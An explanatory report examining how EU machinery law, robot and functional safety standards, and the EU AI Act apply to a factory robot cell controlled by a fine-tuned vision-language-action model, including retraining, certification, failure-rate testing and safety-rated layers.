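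If the reading is right, machinery law gives the arm's maker duties that the model's developer does not have. The maker has to meet the safety requirements relevant to the arm, supply assembly instructions and keep its technical documentation for ten years. If it has reason to believe that the arm does not comply, it has to correct or recall the arm, and tell the authorities if there is a risk. An integrator that wants to know how the original model behaved around people has to get that information from the developer through a contract or under some other law.

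### When the factory retrains the model

A year after delivery, the factory in the example switches to a heavier bracket with a sharper edge. Its own engineers record new demonstrations and fine-tune the model again, without involving the integrator. Responsibility for the new weights depends on whether the retraining is a "substantial modification".

Under the Directive there was little guidance on this. Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* describes how manufacturers, integrators and national bodies had to judge for themselves which changes required a new CE mark. The Regulation now has a definition, and a change has to meet all of its conditions:

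1. Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service. Retraining is a digital change, so it qualifies.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change. This depends on the integrator's documentation. If the integrator provided for retraining on new parts, the factory is using the cell as planned. If it required the weights to stay fixed, or allowed retraining only for parts below a certain weight, the new bracket is outside the plan.
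3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. A heavier, sharper bracket probably does. Retraining on the old parts might too, but nobody would know without testing the new weights around people.
4. The hazard or added risk makes particular protective measures necessary. These are either a guard or protective device that requires a change to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

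Much of what can go wrong in fine-tuning does not make it a substantial modification, because the definition covers only changes that require certain protective measures. Suppose fine-tuning makes the arm worse at avoiding hands, and the factory can fix the problem with another 50 demonstrations that include a dummy hand. Demonstrations are neither a guard nor a protective device, so the fine-tuning would not be a substantial modification even though it made the cell more dangerous. But an authority could object that trained behaviour is not an adequate safeguard and that the cell needs a hand detector connected to its safety controller. The same fine-tuning would then count. The classification therefore depends on an engineering judgement about which remedy is adequate.

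The recitals are looser and refer only to "new significant protective measures", but recitals help to interpret the articles and cannot override them. On the wording of the article, the main cases come out like this:

| What the factory does | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains on the same parts to reduce missed grasps, with no added risk | No | Safety is unaffected |
| Retrains for a sharper bracket within the integrator's limits | No | The integrator foresaw the change |
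| Retrains for a bracket outside those limits, where a fixed tray cover is enough | Probably not | The cover needs no change to the safety control system |
| Retrains for a bracket outside those limits, where the tray needs a hand detector connected to the safety controller | Yes | The change meets every condition |

In the last case, the factory becomes the manufacturer of the modified cell. It has to carry out a new conformity assessment and declare on its sole responsibility that the cell complies. If the cell is one machine in a larger production line, the factory does not have to retest machines that the change does not affect. The Regulation exempts people who modify machinery for their own use, but only if they are not professionals.

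In the other cases, the integrator's declaration stands, even though it was signed for weights that no longer control the arm. The factory still has duties as an employer under workplace safety law, but machinery law does not require anyone to reassess the cell. The rule for resellers is stricter. An importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it changes a product in a way that *might* affect compliance. A dealer that retrained the model before reselling the cell would easily meet that test, but a factory could make the same change without becoming the manufacturer.

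The integrator therefore has to choose whether to allow retraining. If it does, the recitals state that its original risk assessment should cover foreseeable software updates, which means assessing weights that nobody has trained yet. The experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest how difficult that is, since three models trained on identical data differed widely in how well they held still. If the integrator forbids retraining, the customer loses much of the benefit of buying a VLA.

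As a sensible compromise, the integrator could approve a procedure instead of particular weights. The procedure could list the permitted parts, require tests with a dummy hand after each retraining, and prevent the factory from changing the safety-rated layer. The Regulation already requires manufacturers to prevent operators from changing settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if those changes could lead to hazardous situations. The cell may therefore have to reject new weights until they pass the tests. It also has to record evidence of any modification to its installed software, so an investigator should at least be able to find out that someone replaced the weights.

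### When an outside body has to check

The integrator can usually carry out the conformity assessment itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), an official summary, lists six categories that always need an independent assessment, and two involve machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The other is machinery with such systems built in, unless someone has already placed those systems on the market separately.

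For these, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products before sale. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine the individual machine. The last seems the most natural for a one-off cell. If the learning system is built into the machine, the compulsory assessment covers only that system.

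In the example cell, a conventional safety-rated layer performs the safety functions, and the VLA only sorts and delivers parts. No notified body therefore has to examine the VLA, even though it controls when the robot lowers a sharp bracket into the tray.

That could change if the integrator relies on the model for safety. Suppose it trains the arm to hold still when a hand is in the tray, which experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest is possible, and then cites this behaviour in its risk assessment as the reason the bracket will not injure anyone. The behaviour is then a protective measure, and the VLA arguably performs a safety function. If the integrator does the same training but relies on a separate hand detector for protection, the VLA does not perform a safety function.

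Integrators that want to avoid the cost of a notified body therefore have a good reason not to rely on learned caution. This is mostly good, because the evidence for such caution is weak and conventional safeguards are easier to verify, but the model's behaviour around people may never get an independent check.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

Even a learned system that performs a safety function needs a notified body only if it has "self-evolving behaviour", a term the Regulation does not define. The weights in the example cell stay fixed during operation, as they do in most machine-learning products, so a learned safety function in the cell would need a notified body only if learning before delivery counts as self-evolving behaviour.

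CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, argued at the expert group's April 2025 meeting that it does not, and that the term covers only the part of AI that continues to learn after it goes into service. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024), a legal analysis from the University of Oslo, also treats self-evolving behaviour as self-learning, and gives the example of a robot that improves its navigation through experience. The recitals partly support this reading, since they exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the compulsory assessment.

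European Commission officials replied that the criterion is whether people can predict the machine's action or reaction. Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) goes further and includes pre-trained networks whose weights never change after delivery. Both CEMA and Intertek have a commercial interest, since CEMA's members would have to pay for the assessments and Intertek is a testing company that sells compliance services.

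The recitals also support the broad reading. They justify independent assessment by the systems' "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and freezing a model's weights does not make it less opaque or less dependent on its training data. The exclusion also requires both that the software cannot learn or evolve and that somebody has programmed it only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen neural network meets the first condition but not clearly the second, because nobody programmed its responses in the ordinary sense.

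Predictability does not settle the matter either, because it can mean that a system gives repeatable outputs or that its maker can foresee them. A frozen hand detector may give the same output every time for the same image, but its maker cannot be sure in advance how it will respond to a glove that was not in its training data. π0 is unpredictable in both senses, since it also starts each chunk of movement from random numbers. CEMA accepted at the meeting that independent assessment is appropriate for machine-learning systems whose decisions nobody can predict. It objected mainly to including simple, deterministic AI, so the two sides may be closer than their definitions suggest.

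The narrow reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", but the broad one fits the legislators' stated reasons. Until a court decides, an integrator that uses a learned hand detector as a safeguard would be wise to assume it needs a notified body, or to buy a detector that has already been through the assessment. Buying an assessed detector also saves work, because the integrator does not need a new certificate merely for building it into the cell.

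The dispute matters for the example cell even though its VLA performs no safety function, because the Regulation's extra requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy are not restricted to safety functions. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the manufacturer also has to adapt the machine to respond appropriately to people's words and gestures and to communicate what it is about to do. A frozen VLA has to meet these requirements only on the broad reading.

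Mahler sees a practical problem with the limit on task and movement space, because users often set a robot's tasks themselves and change them over time. The limit also would not help with the bracket, since delivering it to the tray is the arm's defined task and the tray is inside its permitted space. The requirement to respond to people is more relevant. It could support an argument that the arm should wait when a worker says "wait" or puts a hand in the way.

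### What the Commission's guide covers so far

The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation that could answer several of these questions. The guide is purely supportive, according to the draft minutes of the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), and officials confirmed at the earlier meeting that only the EU's Court of Justice can give binding interpretations. Manufacturers and notified bodies are still likely to follow the guide in practice.

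Work began in January 2025, with one subgroup responsible for substantial modification and another for AI safety functions and software as a safety component. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the expert group has endorsed four chapters, which cover protection against corruption of software and data, seats and restraints, vibrations, and overhead power lines. The chapter on corruption also explains parts of the rules on control systems, but not the rules on self-evolving behaviour.

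The four endorsed chapters of the guide do not include the one on AI safety functions, and they do not cover substantial modification either. In October the editorial group reported that the draft chapter on AI safety functions still lacked full approval, although the expert group had made AI one of its two priorities in April. The Commission planned to publish the complete guide in the last quarter of 2026 but had not announced a date by 11 November. Ståhl and Romani (2026) point out in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the Commission also has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Regulation itself. An integrator that delivers a cell in late January may therefore have to decide for itself whether a frozen model is self-evolving, and how much retraining to allow its customer.

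## What do the robot and functional safety standards require, and can a learned model meet them?

The robot safety standards require an integrator to find the hazards of the whole cell and to control the serious ones with safety functions that almost never fail. Engineers have no accepted way to show that a large fine-tuned model is reliable enough to serve as one of those functions, so they usually leave the model uncertified and run it inside a safety-rated layer. That layer limits the arm's speed, force and reach, but it doesn't account for what the arm is carrying or why the part's placement matters.

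### How ISO 10218 divides the work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes it as the first major revision since 2011, after nearly eight years of work. Part 1 is for the robot arm's manufacturer and Part 2 is for the integrator. Companies follow the standard voluntarily, as a recognised way to meet machinery law. However, the European version's annex on EU law still refers to the outgoing Machinery Directive.

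Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot arm as partly completed machinery. The maker must design the arm safely, build in functions such as monitored stops and speed limits, and tell the integrator how to use them. *ISO 10218-1:2025—Robots And Robotic Devices Safety*, a summary from the American standards body ANSI, notes that Part 1 does not address the robot as a complete machine.

Part 2 covers the application that the integrator builds with the arm. In BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, a "robot application" includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the equipment. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. Its introduction contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

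In the example cell, the VLA presumably belongs to the task program, so assessing it is the integrator's job, whoever trained it.

Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) also excludes some hazards that matter for a general-purpose model, including inherently dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. Steel brackets are probably within scope, because the standard has requirements on surfaces and edges. But a VLA may well pick up a bottle of acid that arrives in the delivery by mistake. For that hazard, the integrator has to use ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks.

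### The risk assessment, step by step

ISO 12100 sets out the procedure for risk assessment, and ISO 10218-2 adapts it to robots. The integrator starts by defining the limits of the cell: its purpose, the parts it handles and the people near it. In a conventional cell, the integrator can use a drawing to check where the programmed path passes a person. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can produce a different path on every run, so the cautious assumption is that the arm may go anywhere it can reach, at full speed, holding any part supplied to the cell.

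Next, the integrator lists the hazards of every task people do at the cell, including refilling the delivery bin, freeing a jammed part and recording new demonstrations. At the supply tray, the arm could crush a hand, cut it with the bracket or drop the bracket on it.

The integrator then estimates each risk. ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels, offers a method based on three questions, which give these answers for the bracket:

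- How bad is the injury? The edge could sever a tendon, so the injury may be permanent.
- How often is the person exposed? The worker reaches into the tray all day, so exposure is frequent.
- Can the person avoid the harm? The arm moves slowly enough for an alert worker to pull back, so avoidance is possible.

Given these answers, a safety function that controls the risk must meet performance level d (PL d). It would need to meet PL e, the highest level, if the bracket came down too fast to avoid, and PL b if the worst likely injury were a scratch.

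If the customer needs bare brackets, the integrator can't use a holder that covers the edge and has to choose a safety function instead. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists four established ways for people and robots to share a space: stopping the arm while a person is present, letting the person guide it by hand, adjusting its speed to its distance from the person, and limiting its power and force.

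Limiting a robot's force does little to prevent cuts. If a rounded gripper spreads fifty newtons, about the weight of a five-litre bottle of water, over one square centimetre, the pressure is 0.5 newtons per square millimetre. On an edge 20 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide, the same force produces 25 newtons per square millimetre, fifty times as much. A force limit that the integrator chose for the bare gripper is therefore inadequate once the gripper holds a bracket with such an edge.

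For the tray, a monitored stop fits better. A safety-rated sensor detects a hand, and a safety controller keeps the arm still until the hand has gone. The sensor must detect the hand early enough for the arm to stop in time. If a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the sensor and arm need 0.3 seconds to stop the movement, the hand travels 60 centimetres before the arm stops. That is a long way on a workbench, so the integrator may have to slow the arm or fit a barrier that workers must reach around. The sensor also has to ignore the arm's own gripper, or every delivery would stop the cell.

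Finally, the integrator measures stopping times and contact forces in the finished cell, checks the settings of each safety function, and reviews the hazards again in case a safeguard has created a new one.

### What the levels mean

The performance level (PL) and the safety integrity level (SIL) both express how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work when somebody needs it. A sensor fault that stops the arm for no reason is a nuisance but not a dangerous failure. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the bands are:

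| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | a | none |
| 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | b | 1 |
| 1 to 3 in a million | c | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | d | 2 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e | 3 |
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | none | 4 |

ISO 10218-1, which covers the arm itself, requires PL d or SIL 2 for Class II robots and PL b or SIL 1 for the less hazardous Class I, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

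A level applies to a complete safety function, so the dangerous failure rates of its parts add up. Suppose the tray sensor has 0.1 dangerous failures per million hours, the safety controller 0.05 and the arm's stopping function 0.4. The total is 0.55, which is within PL d. If the integrator replaced the sensor with a learned hand detector and could show only that it fails dangerously fewer than ten times per million hours, the function would no longer qualify for PL d, however reliable the other parts were.

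### IEC 61508 and the safety manual

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic safety systems. Machine builders mostly use ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508. IEC (2026) reissued IEC 62061 in consolidated form in March. IEC 61508 matters here because it contains the underlying method and its new edition is the first to define which kinds of AI it covers.

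IEC published the second edition of IEC 61508 in April 2010 (IEC, 2010), and it is still current. The final vote on the general part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), but the new edition is not yet out. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The standard organises work into a "safety lifecycle" that runs from the first concept to scrapping the equipment. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the new general part, engineers analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, and allocate each one to a system. They then build, install and validate the systems, maintain them, and control later modifications.

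In the example cell, one requirement might be that the arm never lowers a part while a hand is in the tray. The integrator allocates this requirement to the sensor, the controller and the arm's stopping function, and an assessor can later trace every test back to it.

The lifecycle covers two kinds of failure. A random failure happens when hardware breaks or wears out, such as a relay sticking. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design or procedures and can be removed only by changing them. The bracket coming down on a hand would be a systematic failure, since no hardware has broken and the same failure can recur until somebody changes the training or adds a safeguard.

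Engineers can calculate random failure rates from component data, but according to the IEC draft, they generally cannot do this for systematic failures. The standard instead prescribes how to specify, design, review and test a system, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A company that meets all the requirements may claim the target failure rate. A SIL claim for conventional software therefore depends mainly on how engineers developed it, and only partly on how many hours it has run without trouble.

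The integrator doesn't repeat this work for every component it buys. IEC (2025), the draft hardware part, calls for suppliers of safety-related components to provide a safety manual and diagnostic data. The manual gives the conditions under which the supplier's claims hold. For a tray sensor, these would include the smallest object it detects, its response time, how to mount it, how often to test it and when to replace it. If the integrator mounts the sensor at the wrong height, the certificate is no longer good evidence, but the manual makes the mistake easy to find.

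The IEC draft has a compulsory annex on the safety manual for software, which includes a section on justifying the manual's claims. A VLA's developer would find such a manual hard to write. The manual could describe tests of the released weights, but fine-tuning changes those weights, so the integrator would install a component that the manual does not describe.

### Why a learned policy fits badly

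ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, notes that established functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. TR 5469 identifies several conflicts between machine learning and the usual functional safety methods, and all of these conflicts apply to the example cell.

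The most basic problem is that a learned model has no complete specification. The integrator has 300 demonstrations instead, and none of them corresponds to the requirement that the arm keep away from hands, so an assessor has nothing to trace a test back to. The original VLA may have learned something relevant from other data, which makes the report's claim that "What is not in the data cannot be learned" slightly too strong, but the integrator cannot rely on that earlier learning.

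A VLA also has no readable program. Engineers normally design some tests from the requirements and others from the code, to exercise every branch. The model's billions of weights contain no identifiable branch for a hand in the tray, so engineers cannot show that their tests cover the part that handles it.

Safety measures inside a model are also hard to change without affecting its other behavior. In a conventional system, an engineer can add a check for hands and test it without disturbing the check on speed. But if the integrator tries to fix the bracket problem by adding 50 demonstrations with a dummy hand, training may also change how the arm handles bolts.

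Every fine-tune then produces a changed item. For the software part of the coming edition, IEC (2026) lists new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a modification. With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change affects only one module and repeat only the tests for that module. This is not easy to show for a model after full fine-tuning has adjusted every weight. Low-rank adaptation changes fewer numbers, but they still affect the output for every scene.

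### Three million hours without a failure

An integrator that cannot show how a model was specified might try to show reliability from its record instead. Very little mathematics is needed to see how long that takes. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for λ:

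λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Two weeks of testing (80 hours) without a dangerous failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3/80 per hour, or about one every 27 hours. PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that would take about three million hours of testing without one, or 750 years for a single cell running 4,000 hours a year. PL e would take 30 million hours. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the time needed for PL d rises to about 4.7 million hours.

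Identical cells can pool their operating hours, so a thousand of them could collect three million hours in about nine months. This is one reason a long service record is useful evidence for a mass-produced sensor. IEC 61508 has an annex on equipment "proven in use", which IEC is revising for the third edition. But if a thousand integrators each fine-tune their own copy of a VLA, they have a thousand different models, and it is doubtful that they can pool their hours.

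The calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble those in use. Three million hours of testing with an empty tray would not show how the arm behaves near a hand. TR 5469 makes the same point about statistical testing, and recommends including rare but serious events more often than they occur in use.

Suppose the worker reaches into the tray early five times in an eight-hour shift. To stay under one dangerous failure in a million hours, the arm may fail in at most 1.6 of every million such reaches. By the 3/n rule, the integrator needs about 1.9 million trials with a dummy hand and no failures. At one trial a minute, that takes about three and a half years of continuous testing instead of several centuries, but the next fine-tune would still make the result out of date. Simulation could speed up the testing, but the integrator would have to show that the simulated hands, lighting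 and contacts are realistic.

These figures show how little a normal amount of testing can establish, not that a VLA is dangerous. They matter only if the integrator cites the model's cautious behavior as a safeguard, because the VLA needs no PL or SIL if other equipment protects the worker.

### What the AI documents propose

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI in two ways, first by how far existing methods can handle the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, but suitable ones exist. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them may be Class I.

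The other distinction is how close the AI is to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety-related system | A learned hand detector that stops the arm |
| B | Helps engineers to develop that system, but does not run in it | A model that drafts code for the safety controller |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A VLA whose movements make the tray sensor stop the arm more often |
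| D | Is outside the safety function and has no effect on it, thanks to separation and control of its behaviour | A VLA that cannot change or overload the safety-rated layer |

At level D, the integrator can use existing methods for any class of model. At the other levels, there is no accepted method for a Class III model. It therefore matters a great deal whether the VLA in the example cell is at level C or D.

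Integrators would like to claim level D, but the report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Fine-tuning could easily do that. If the new weights send the arm towards an occupied tray ten times as often, the tray sensor has to work ten times as often, and any hand it tends to miss is in danger more often. Integrators have the strongest argument for level D if they design a safety-rated layer for the worst case, in which the arm heads for the tray every time a hand is there. A change in the model's behaviour could then do little to increase the risk.

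For Class II models, the report describes checks on training and test data that start from the hazard analysis. Each hazard should have enough matching data to cover the reasonable variations, and the results should stay stable under small changes. For the tray, the data would need to include hands of different sizes and skin tones, with and without gloves, arriving from different directions at different stages of the movement. This would be a large improvement on 300 demonstrations with no hands, but the report warns that such checks do not guarantee that training has produced the intended behaviour.

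The report also describes three ways to build a system around a model. The first is a simple back-up controller that takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. The second is to use several models and compare their outputs. Three models trained on the same 300 demonstrations would share the same gap, so the report recommends varying the data, teams and technology. The third is a "safety cage", which restricts the model's output to a safe range.

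TR 5469 is only informative, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, describes Part 1 as covering AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI (as in the example cell), and AI as a development tool. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 will give examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

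The draft third edition of IEC 61508 applies to Class I software directly and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, though a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. If the third edition appears before TS 22440, its rule for Class II models will refer integrators to unpublished requirements.

### What the safety-rated layer stops

Until then, the practical solution is a safety cage, which in the example cell is the safety-rated layer. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes its parts, such as guards, light curtains, safety controllers and safe stopping functions in drives, as mature and widely used. Each operates without information about how the model works, so an integrator can fine-tune the VLA as often as it likes without recertifying the force limit.

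Each function, however, responds only to what it measures:

| Safety function | What it measures | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | How fast the arm moves | A fast swing towards the worker | A slow movement that puts a sharp part in the wrong place |
| Force limit | How hard the arm pushes | Crushing a hand against the tray | A cut from an edge at low force |
| Limit on reach | Where the arm is | Movement into the worker's side of the bench | A dangerous act inside the permitted area |
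| Tray sensor with monitored stop | Whether something is in the tray | A bracket coming down on a hand | A bracket left edge up in an empty tray |

The last row shows that the layer depends on the integrator's foresight. Once the integrator has identified the danger of early reaching, a conventional sensor can protect the hand whatever the model does. But suppose the fine-tuned arm learns to stand brackets on their long side because they fit better that way. It places one in an empty tray with the sharp edge pointing up, and ten seconds later the worker reaches in without looking. The layer would not intervene, because the arm kept to its limits on speed, force and reach, and no hand was in the tray when it moved. As in HazardArena, the movement is ordinary and the danger comes from the object and the situation.

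A stricter layer would need to identify the part in the gripper and its orientation. Conventional safety sensors do not do this, and a camera system that does is likely to use machine learning, which brings back the original problem. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried a version of this approach. It used a language model to translate written safety rules into conditions that a computer can check, and ran perception, computing and control on two parallel channels. The paper presents the prototype as a path towards PL d, not as a certified product. Duplicate channels protect well against a broken chip, but if both use the same perception model and one fails to recognise a glove, the other probably will too.

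Tightening the limits also has drawbacks. Kube and colleagues report concerns from industry that overly cautious stops and interruptions reduce efficiency. An arm that stops whenever a worker leans forward is safe, but the factory may soon want to loosen the settings. According to TR 5469, limits that are too simple can also leave a learned component merely copying the limiter, leaving little reason to use it.

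A mechanical remedy is often better. The integrator could send brackets down a separate chute, or shape the tray so that they can only lie flat. Neither measure needs a model that recognises danger, and both keep working after the next fine-tune. However, they sacrifice some of the flexibility for which the customer bought a VLA, and the integrator still has to identify the hazard first.

### Models that engineers can verify

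Some researchers are trying to make part of the learned system itself verifiable, which means proving that a network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a defined range. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than testing examples. Current tools can verify only small networks, so *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits the robot's policy in two.

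A large model converts the camera image and instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, uses these numbers and readings from simple safety sensors to choose the action. The researchers verify only the small network. They require it to avoid unsafe actions for given sensor readings whatever numbers the large model sends, so a mistake by the large model should not cause an unsafe action.

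They tested the design, called FEARL, on mobile robots that navigate around obstacles. Verification covered between 79% and 99% of the possible inputs in the main simulated experiments. For the rest, a "shield" checks each action while the robot is running and replaces unsafe ones. With the shield on, the simulated robots had no safety violations. The shield lowered the success rate most in the version built on SmolVLA, an existing VLA, where it fell from 80.1% to 68.2%.

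The team ran 18 trials with the shield on a physical robot and recorded no collisions, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of trials either way. This result is promising, but with only 18 trials, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The verification is also probabilistic. In simulation, the team aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs were unsafe.

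Because the proof covers every possible message from the large model, an integrator could in principle fine-tune that model, leave the small network untouched and keep the certificate. This is the most attractive feature for integrators, but the experiments did not test it directly. One weakness is that the 0.5% is a share of possible inputs, not of operating time. A fine-tuned model might lead the robot into those situations more often than the original did, so the robot could become less safe while the certificate remained formally valid.

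FEARL's setting also differs from the example cell. Its robots choose from three or four actions, such as turning left or moving forward, while π0 outputs chunks of continuous arm movements. More importantly, engineers have to express each safety rule in terms of the simple sensors. They could probably do this for "Do not lower the gripper while something is in the tray". Corsi and colleagues say that the method cannot yet handle rules that depend on recognising objects in an image, such as a rule against putting a glass near the edge of a table. Recognising that the bracket is standing edge up in the tray is the same kind of problem.

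## When does the EU AI Act apply to the model, and when to the robot cell?

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for AI models and for AI systems, which are the products and software built with those models. In the example cell, the VLA is a model. The system is the VLA plus the software that connects it to the cameras and arm. Most of the Act's duties probably apply to neither, because a VLA that outputs only movements is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model, and the cell is unlikely to count as high-risk while conventional equipment performs its safety functions. The developer of the vision-language model inside the VLA is the most likely to have duties under the Act, although it is the least involved with the factory.

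### The test for a general-purpose model

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems. Developers would find that hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if it meets two conditions:

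1. Its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication).
2. It can generate language, as text or speech, or it can generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose 10^23 floating-point operations because developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. It chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

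The test is only indicative. A model that passes it but can do only a narrow set of tasks does not count, and a model that fails it can still count if it is exceptionally general. The guidelines aren't binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act that day.

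Developers can estimate the number of operations for a typical language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text or image) that the model processes during training. The Commission gives several unnamed models as examples. Training one with 1.7 billion weights on 36 trillion tokens took about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, well above the threshold. Training a larger model, with 3.8 billion weights, on only 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, just below the threshold.

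### Applying the test to a VLA and its base model

The vision-language model underneath a VLA generates text, so it meets the second condition. Whether it counts as a general-purpose model then depends on how much data its developer trained it on. By the formula, a model with 3 billion weights, such as PaliGemma, crosses the threshold at about 5.6 trillion tokens, and one with 2 billion, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B, crosses it at about 8.3 trillion. Some developers of small language models now use several times that much, so many recent base models are probably general-purpose models, though not all.

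A VLA that outputs only movements, such as π0, does not meet the second condition, however much computing was used to train it. The Commission's closest examples are a model that only plays chess and one that only simulates physical systems, which both stay outside the category even at 10^24 operations.

The comparison is imperfect because chess is a single task, while developers promote robot foundation models for their breadth. A developer's opponent could argue that π0 is one of the exceptions, general enough to count without language. One of the Act's recitals gives this argument some support, since it treats models as general if they have at least a billion weights and are trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". π0 has 3.3 billion weights, although it is debatable whether copying recorded demonstrations is self-supervision. π0 probably does not qualify, because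 everything it does is a form of moving objects, and integrators usually have to fine-tune it before it does any one job well.

A VLA that also answers in words is harder to classify. It meets the second condition, but whether it meets the first depends on whether its developer must count the operations someone else used to train the vision-language model. The Commission tells developers to include inherited weights when they estimate the "cumulative" computing of the largest models. For all other models, it counts whatever contributed directly to "parameter updates in the model", but does not say whether this includes updates made before the developer obtained the weights.

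Such a VLA must also be general to count as a general-purpose AI model. The Commission excludes a model that only transcribes speech, even though it produces text and exceeds the threshold. By the same reasoning, a VLA that can only announce its next step ("pick up the bolt") probably doesn't qualify, while one that can still discuss a photograph probably does. This gives developers an awkward incentive to drop image-and-text training, which seemed to help VLAs keep general knowledge in tests by Kachaev and colleagues, because they are more likely to have legal duties if the model keeps its general language abilities.

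### What happens when somebody modifies a model

The "provider" of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as putting the model on the market, even if they are free. Providers have several duties, including documenting the model for firms that build on it, with exemptions for some open-source releases.

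Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission uses a one-third rule: the modification must take more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. (For the largest models, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, it is a third of 10^25.)

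Suppose the integrator fine-tunes 3 billion weights on 1.6 billion tokens, for instance 2 million training examples of 800 tokens each. The formula gives

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1.6 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^19 operations

This is roughly a thousandth of the fallback threshold, which the integrator would reach only by training on nearly two trillion tokens. The formula is meant for language models and is only approximate for a VLA, but even a tenfold error would leave the result far below the threshold. In practice, no integrator becomes a provider by fine-tuning on a few hundred demonstrations.

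The rule's outcome is less clear for the developer of a VLA. Ten thousand hours of robot data, recorded 50 times a second, contain 1.8 billion readings. Training a 3.3-billion-weight model once on each reading, at 900 tokens apiece, would take about 3.2 × 10^22 operations, almost exactly the fallback threshold. These numbers are illustrative and are not those of π0. They suggest that a developer that turns someone else's vision-language model into a VLA that can talk could fall on either side of the threshold. If the finished model only moves an arm, the threshold hardly matters, because the model is probably no longer general-purpose.

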